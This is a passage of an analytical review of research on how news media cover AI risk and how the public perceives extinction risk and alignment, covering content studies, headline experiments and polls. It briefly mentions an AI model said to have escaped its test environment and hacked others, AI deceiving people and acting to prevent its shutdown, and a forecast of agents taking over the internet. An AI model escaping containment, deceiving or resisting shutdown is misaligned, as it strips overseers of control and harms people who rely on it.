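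Fast and Horvitz's results depend on how many workers had to apply a label to a paragraph before it counted. They checked this for military uses of AI. When one worker was enough, 81% of the labelled paragraphs really were about military uses. When they required two, all of them were, but they missed 41% of the genuine ones. They accepted one because some fears were so rare. Only 231 paragraphs in thirty years were labelled as mentioning loss of control, and if that label was as reliable as the military one, about 44 of those were mislabelled. A constant error rate would inflate every year's figure but would not create a rising trend, so the tripling is more trustworthy than the level.

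Coverage of AI risks may have increased later in other newspapers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the archive of The Wall Street Journal, where the share of articles about AI risks stayed low until 2016.

### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. A program tagged every sentence about AI with "semantic frames", the kinds of situation that its words call up, such as a warning or a risky situation. After the launch, the number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

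That rise is less impressive than it looks, because the articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8, and each mention is another chance for a word about danger to appear. If the chance per mention had stayed the same, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share to roughly 47%.

Ryazanov and colleagues have better evidence of a change. Danger-related frames grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, a measure that doesn't depend on how much each article discusses AI. Two coders also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger or the sentence took no side. The coders agreed on more than 75% of sentences, but that rate isn't corrected for chance, so kappa would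 be lower.

Much of the new worry was about specific misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences describing vague threats, without explaining what AI might do, also roughly doubled, to about 30%. The share of the warning frame tripled. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of that March's open letter and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement.

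Part of the shift may come from a different mix of outlets. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles predate the launch, and the Indian sites had published little about AI until then. A researcher would have to compare each site's coverage before and after the launch to separate a change in journalism from a change in the sample.

### AI harms in six countries

Allaham and colleagues examined news from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and to summarise every harm in them, which gave 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. The model then put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

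The researchers checked the model against 300 harms they had labelled themselves. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found, was 0.90 out of 1. The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned each category. One article can mention several categories.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
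|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality and environment | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
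| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Statistical tests showed differences between countries in every category except privacy and security. The biggest gap was in economic and environmental harm, which 45% of the South African articles mentioned, compared with 25% of the Israeli ones. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, even in small samples. But one website, Daily Maverick, supplied 72% of the South African articles, and The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli ones, so the gap may reflect differences between the two newsrooms as much as between the countries.

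Allaham and colleagues also sorted US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right mentioned economic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles, compared with 37% for outlets on the left and 40% for those on the centre-right. Outlets on the right mentioned malicious use more often than those on the left (43% compared with 36%), as well as discrimination and toxic content (36% compared with 25%).

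Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they usually meant something different by it, and the codebook puts both kinds of story in the same category. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down Black applicants and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

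The right-wing sample is also small and unusual. Three sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and Daily Caller, supplied about three-quarters of it, and NewsBusters's purpose is to accuse other media of liberal bias, so the study is better evidence about those sites than about conservative journalism in general.

### How much coverage is about extinction

The seven categories don't show how much coverage is about extinction, because extinction has no category of its own. It falls under safety failures and limitations, together with systems that don't work well. Allaham and colleagues noticed that outlets on the left used this category mostly for weaknesses, such as ChatGPT's flimsy guardrails, while outlets on the right wrote about AI that could annihilate humankind. The category's 20% share therefore includes both complaints that AI is unreliable and complaints that it is overwhelmingly powerful.

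An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers 27 countries over the same period and does count existential risk separately. Its definition includes extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. Of 16,312 articles, 7.24% mentioned such a risk, compared with 50.6% for societal harms such as job losses and deception, and 32.9% for legal and rights-related harms such as privacy violations and discrimination. The 16,312 were apparently the articles that reported a harm, out of 42,853 that the researchers downloaded. If so, existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all the articles about AI.

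The 7.24% figure for existential risk is rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o did much worse on these narrower categories, with an F1 score of 0.60, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. For some of the categories the researchers kept, only 60% to 65% of the model's labels were right. If 65% of its existential risk labels were right and it caught 80% of the genuine cases (an assumed figure), the true share would be 7.24% × 0.65 / 0.80, or about 5.9%. Even with errors of that kind, articles mentioning present harms were far more common.

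That result counts against the claim that talk of extinction had crowded everyday harm out of the news, at least up to late 2024. Critics who say talk of extinction distracts from environmental damage have a better case. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found environmental harm in only 1.86% of articles, about a quarter of the figure for existential risk. But journalists might have covered the environment just as little if nobody had mentioned extinction. Evidence for the distraction claim would have to show that coverage of other harms fell when extinction was in the news.

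Existential risk was more common in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each) than in North America (6.7%), and in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). These counts give a passing mention the same weight as a whole article, and a front-page story the same weight as a brief item, so they measure what journalists published, not what people read. They also don't measure how coverage affects readers. The University of Zurich reports an experiment in which people who saw apocalyptic warnings stayed alert to present harms.

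All of these samples end before the wave of coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Among the 2026 papers, Piper and Pearman's sample ends in September 2024 and the Wall Street Journal series ends in December 2025. The share of articles about extinction was almost certainly higher in September 2026 than in 2024. Researchers could measure the rise by applying one codebook to the same outlets for a few months before and after 8 September.

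### How much coverage is promotional

Critics of hype usually cite a figure from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed 760 articles published over eight months in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' new products, announcements or initiatives, according to Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

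An article about a product is not necessarily an advertisement for it, since a reporter can cover a launch and criticize the product. The later studies measure tone or harm instead. In the six-country sample, 12,385 of the 31,252 downloaded articles, or 40%, reported any harm from AI. The other 60% include favourable articles and neutral ones that mention AI only in passing.

Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with other articles from the same news organisations, using GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to label each one positive, neutral or negative. In North America, AI articles were negative less often than the others (33.1% versus 40.8%). In China, India and the Middle East, 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative.

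GPT-4o and Gemini also identified the moral of each story. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation". When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally more negative tone of North American news, the gap shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because journalists may write negatively about AI when they are worried about it. The labels may also be unreliable, since the two models agreed only loosely on which keywords were most common.

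None of these studies counts hype claims. A cheerful article about a new medical scanner may be accurate, and a gloomy one about mass unemployment may exaggerate what AI can do. To count hype, coders would have to check each claim against evidence, as anyone can now do with PwC's 2017 forecast. This is slow and much harder than counting cheerful words.

### Who gets quoted

In the British study, industry supplied a third of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. The Oxford Martin School's press release gives this figure as a third of articles, while Gorey (2019), in *Should we believe the hype?*, gives it as a third of unique sources. Gorey's version fits better with a follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, which reports that academics made up about 17% of sources. Government supplied about a sixth as many sources as industry,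 so perhaps 5% or 6% of the total.

Journalists also return to the same few academics. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on British and American news which found that ten scholars received 70% of press attention to AI academics. Only 6% of the experts in that sample were women. Reporting is also concentrated. Another study they cite found that Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles about AI. A few people's opinions about AI, whether hopeful or fearful, can therefore reach a very large audience.

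Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles from 2018. He sold cars with AI features and had also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, so the number of mentions doesn't show whether he was promoting AI or warning about it. The same problem affects the third of sources who came from industry, because a chief executive who promises a cure for cancer is counted the same way as one who warns of extinction.

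Ryazanov and colleagues report that experts and political and business leaders became more prominent in AI news coverage after ChatGPT's release. They infer this from a rise in frames for statements and leadership, not from a list of who spoke. Part of the rise in statement frames comes from reporters writing that ChatGPT itself "said" something.

Lewis and colleagues cite a study of Chinese articles about ChatGPT in which journalists also drew repeatedly on technology companies and their executives. None of these studies shows how often journalists quote campaign groups, so it is unclear whether groups that warn about extinction get more space than groups that campaign on bias or jobs.

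### Why the counts disagree

Brennen and colleagues describe coverage that amplifies the industry's claims, Ryazanov and colleagues describe a turn towards alarm, and Piper and Pearman find AI news less negative than other news. Differences in time and place explain some of this apparent conflict, but the categories the studies use also explain a lot of it. For example, a story about a bank buying an AI system to stop criminals from tricking its customers with cloned voices could be classed as promoting AI or as warning about it.

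| Researchers | What they record | Likely label for the bank story |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | What prompted the story | Industry product |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Danger words in sentences about AI | Danger |
| Allaham and colleagues | Harms that the article reports | Malicious use |
| Piper and Pearman | Tone and moral | Positive or neutral, with a moral about innovation |

All four labels are reasonable. One such article would add to the evidence both that the press promotes AI and that it frightens people.

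People have also read a single study in opposite ways. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* presents the result as evidence that journalists were more critical than people had assumed. Lewis and colleagues cite the same research to show that journalists sustain hype, because the newspapers never really questioned whether AI would transform society. Both readings are fair, because journalists can worry about a technology and still take its importance for granted, which is what Vinsel accused critics of doing.

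### What a count can't explain

Content analyses don't show why journalists wrote the stories, even when the counts are accurate. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gives two reasons for negative stories. He is not surprised that they get more clicks, and he also thinks that praising a company holds nobody to account. Coders would classify an article the same way whether the reporter wanted clicks or wanted to expose wrongdoing.

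The prominence of product stories also has several possible explanations. Gorey, a technology reporter, says that most of his inbox is comments and announcements from companies. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, points to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, and told Gorey that some academics were wary of journalists who had misquoted them. Under those conditions, company news would dominate even if journalists didn't believe the hype and publishers didn't profit from it.

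Interviews can supply some of what the counts leave out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews. The interviewees work in AI, so the study explains how they make sense of the debate, but not why editors chose particular stories.

Researchers could also test one commercial motive directly, because several publishers have signed deals with OpenAI and the dates are public. If a newspaper's coverage of OpenAI became friendlier after its deal while coverage at similar papers without deals did not, that would be reasonable evidence that the money mattered. Finding no change would count against the suspicion that AI companies can buy favourable coverage this way.

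## What the public understands about AI risk and alignment

Experiments and polls are needed to show what readers made of the coverage, because article counts show only what journalists wrote. A randomised experiment has tested one part of the criti-hype argument, the distraction claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does.

### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick a flattering result afterwards.

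One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that tone and political slant would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

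| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
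| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result if its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have met that threshold by luck, and they adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

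The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Worry about present harms mostly rose too, though usually by too little to rule out chance. Only one result fits the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment didn't repeat it. The June result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop as large as May's is unlikely. The two experiments differed, however. In May people rated one statement of each kind and half of them were British, while in June they rated every statement and all were American.

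Reading a few frightening headlines about AI doesn't make people less concerned about bias or job losses, at least not by much or right away. Years of coverage could have a different effect. The control group had also lived through more than a year of stories about ChatGPT and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many.

Rating scales are also a lenient test of the claim, because people can give every danger nine out of ten even though their attention is limited. Hoes and Gilardi partly dealt with this by asking people in the first two experiments to rank the risks as well, and they report that present harms remained the top concerns.

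In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans were "very concerned" about misleading deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, draws on these experiments to make a reasonable case that fears about AI reinforce each other. A person who hears that companies can't control their future models has some reason to worry about the current ones. The February result fits this idea, but the June results are too weak to confirm it.

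Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which men and women of both political leanings reacted to messages about AI risk. The safety message that worked with all of them started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and mentioned future catastrophes only at the end. Campaigners who want to warn about extinction therefore have a reason to talk more about present harms.

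### Legislators' time

Even if voters worry about every AI risk at once, a committee that spends time on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted in this way, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

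*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the claim into steps. To argue that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms, defenders need to show that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the extra investment made people neglect present harms. The paper finds the second step doubtful because ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Against the third step, it notes that companies worry a good deal about present harms that damage their brands.

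Researchers could use existing records to test whether doom talk has distracted legislators. They could count the hours of committee hearings, or the grants and regulators' staff, devoted to extinction and to present harms before and after May 2023. Until somebody does this, any answer is conjecture.

### One public, many headlines

Polls about whether AI could cause human extinction seem to contradict each other. A Politico poll in September 2026 led to the headlines *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026). Three months earlier, YouGov (2026) had written that "most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat". The 63% in the Politico poll combines people who called the risk almost certain (17%), significant (20%) or moderate (26%). People who see a moderate risk aren't necessarily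 terrified, and without them the figure is 37%.

The table compares the main polls. The October 2025 figure and some of the Politico details come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the poll by The Argument, a magazine. The autumn figures come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

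| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March to April 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, will everyone on Earth die? | 22% agree, 50% disagree |
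| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

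Differences in question wording could produce most of this spread even if people's beliefs stayed the same. Suppose that 25 of 100 people put the chance of extinction at 60%, 40 put it at 10%, and 35 put it close to zero. Then 25% would tell a pollster that extinction is likely, and probably 65% would say the risk is at least moderate. More than 65% might say they are "concerned", since even a tiny chance of everyone dying is unpleasant to think about.

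"Concerned" is the vaguest of these words. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that people could take the question to be about either how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think extinction would be.

In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Few of that 25% can really have expected an alien invasion, so many people evidently use "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". This helps explain why the YouGov question for Yahoo got 53% and The Argument's got 27%.

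YouGov also asked in 2026 how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI. The gap is within the margin of error, but if people were estimating probabilities, concern about technology in general should have been at least as high, since that includes both AI and nuclear weapons. They may be reacting to the topic more than judging how likely extinction is.

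The "not sure" option also explains part of the 28-point gap between the two headline figures. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so excluding the others narrows the gap by about 9 points. The remaining 19 or so could come from Quinnipiac's softer wording ("could potentially threaten") or from September's warnings, and the two polls provide no way to separate these effects.

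Support for a pause depends just as much on the options offered, so both campaigners for a pause and their opponents can find a poll result that suits them. Politico found 48% in favor of pausing AI development and 31% in favor of continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

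### What changed in September

SmarterArticles writes that the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay "did move the numbers". This may be right, but the article's evidence is a comparison of Politico's 63% with YouGov's 53% from the previous year, and the two polls used different questions.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Two other polls asked similar questions about the pace of AI. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found in October that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". The most intense fortnight of doom claims so far had little visible effect on these measures. But neither question is about extinction, where an effect would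 be most likely to appear.

The best series on extinction ends too early. YouGov has asked the same question about the end of the human race since 2023:

| Date of YouGov's poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

The figures come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 survey. Each poll has a margin of error of up to about four points, so only the 2024 dip and the recovery from it are clear. Another round with the same wording would test September's effect much better than any of the new polls.

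Public attitudes towards AI were already worsening before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive. SmarterArticles reports that the share of people telling Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. A rise in concern this autumn could simply continue that trend.

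In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to name it among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without naming AI as a top issue. The remaining 2% or so make up roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in 18 among everyone else who named AI. This suggests that many of the 27% hold the belief loosely. The weak link between belief and priorities also limits how much pressure doom claims can put on politicians.

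### What people know about alignment

A person can fear that AI will kill everyone without knowing anything about alignment, such as why a system with the wrong goal might deceive its developers or resist shutdown.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that systems can take actions to prevent a shutdown. About three in five had a moderate overall score on the quiz. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that high scorers were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to build it. That link partly results from the quiz's design, because knowing about AI's dangerous abilities raises the score. The finding that most people don't know about these abilities is more reliable.

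According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of adults in March felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. Self-ratings measure knowledge less well than a quiz would, but these show no sign that the public is learning quickly.

YouGov's spring survey asked how AI compares with professionals now and how it will compare in ten years. The question doesn't mention danger, but the answers may be the most revealing.

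| Task | AI better than people now | AI better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The public apparently expects almost no progress in AI over a decade. Some respondents may have hurried through two long grids of similar questions, but the pattern holds across nearly every task. In the same survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, which is odd because most arguments for that outcome depend on AI becoming far more capable than it is. Either people imagine a catastrophe that doesn't require much improvement, such as a military system going wrong, or they have never connected the two questions.

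Experts often blame films for public misunderstanding of AI. In interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they complained that Hollywood and science fiction distract people from what the technology can currently do. One granted that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about but doubted that they show where the greatest risk lies. These are informed opinions about the public, and the study did not measure what filmgoers believe.

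For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis and colleagues grouped the words in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts by how they appear together. One Twitter group, labelled "Sci-fi Movies", has "robocop" and "terminator" among its closest words. The closest words for "Existential Risk" are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", which describe outcomes rather than how training could go wrong. The paper also lists topics such as dystopia, killer robots and bias, but none about alignment. However, the Twitter data stop in April 2023, and the list is only a selection.

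The study's 57 interviews, with 44 people who work in AI, suggest that confusion about alignment isn't limited to the public. Several of them saw AI as a machine that follows orders. One, who had sat on an ethics committee for a large international organisation, argued that AI can't be evil if it only carries out its instructions, but the alignment worry is that it may not carry them out. A researcher at a leading lab gave a better-informed reason to doubt that worry, saying that the models of 2023 were a jumble of personalities and probably had no overarching goal.

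Anthis and colleagues argue that people tend to place AI somewhere between a tool and a humanlike coworker. If so, people would have trouble imagining a system that is nothing like a person and still doesn't do what its makers want. This idea is plausible but untested. The researchers recruited their interviewees from LinkedIn events, one author coded all the transcripts, and they say their methods can't support strong causal claims.

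They also suggest that simplification can make a warning backfire. When told "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation", investors may hear only "superintelligence is coming". Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Sam Altman credited in 2023 with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman is right, the best-known doom claims helped create the industry, although Yudkowsky meant them to do the opposite and did not gain a company from them.

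### Whether people believe the messengers

Most of the public didn't share the view of many commentators that the September warnings were marketing. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, and about half thought the leaders meant it. Two weeks later, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

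These results are compatible. People often believe an admission from someone they distrust because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Distrust could even make the warning more frightening, since a voter may think Amodei is sincere about the danger but not trust him to handle it. Neither poll asked people for their reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

Researchers could measure how far people discount a company's warning by showing everyone the same sentence about extinction and randomly attributing it to a lab's chief executive, a professor with no ties to the industry, or nobody. YouGov came close to this in its June survey, which asked people whether they agreed with statements by Altman, Yudkowsky, Google's Sundar Pichai and Pope Leo. The survey left the pope's name off his statement. A second version with the names attached would have shown how each name affects agreement.

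Evidence that failed predictions reduce trust is even thinner. Concern in YouGov's series fell from 43% to 36% during 2024, as one would expect if people had heard the warnings of 2023, seen nothing terrible happen and relaxed. But it was back at 43% by the following June, so any loss of credibility didn't last. AI also improved a great deal in between, which could have revived the fear by itself. The most famous forecasts haven't failed yet, because their dates are years away. Amodei predicted that by September 2027 a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet, and Quinnipiac could ask its question about trust again that autumn.

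Independent researchers have the most to lose if suspicion of the companies spreads to them. Trust in scientists who work on AI had held up before September. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report (2026) found patterns similar to those in its 2022 survey, with Republicans and Democrats differing in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Anthis and colleagues think the charge of a "marketing ploy" spreads easily, particularly after scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its machines could do. The charge can also be made against people with nothing to sell. An interviewee in the study by Anthis and colleagues said he stops listening whenever he hears the word "catastrophic", and didn't say it depended on who was speaking. He is one person, but pollsters could find out how many share his reaction by asking Politico's question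 about marketing stunts again, with university professors in place of AI leaders.
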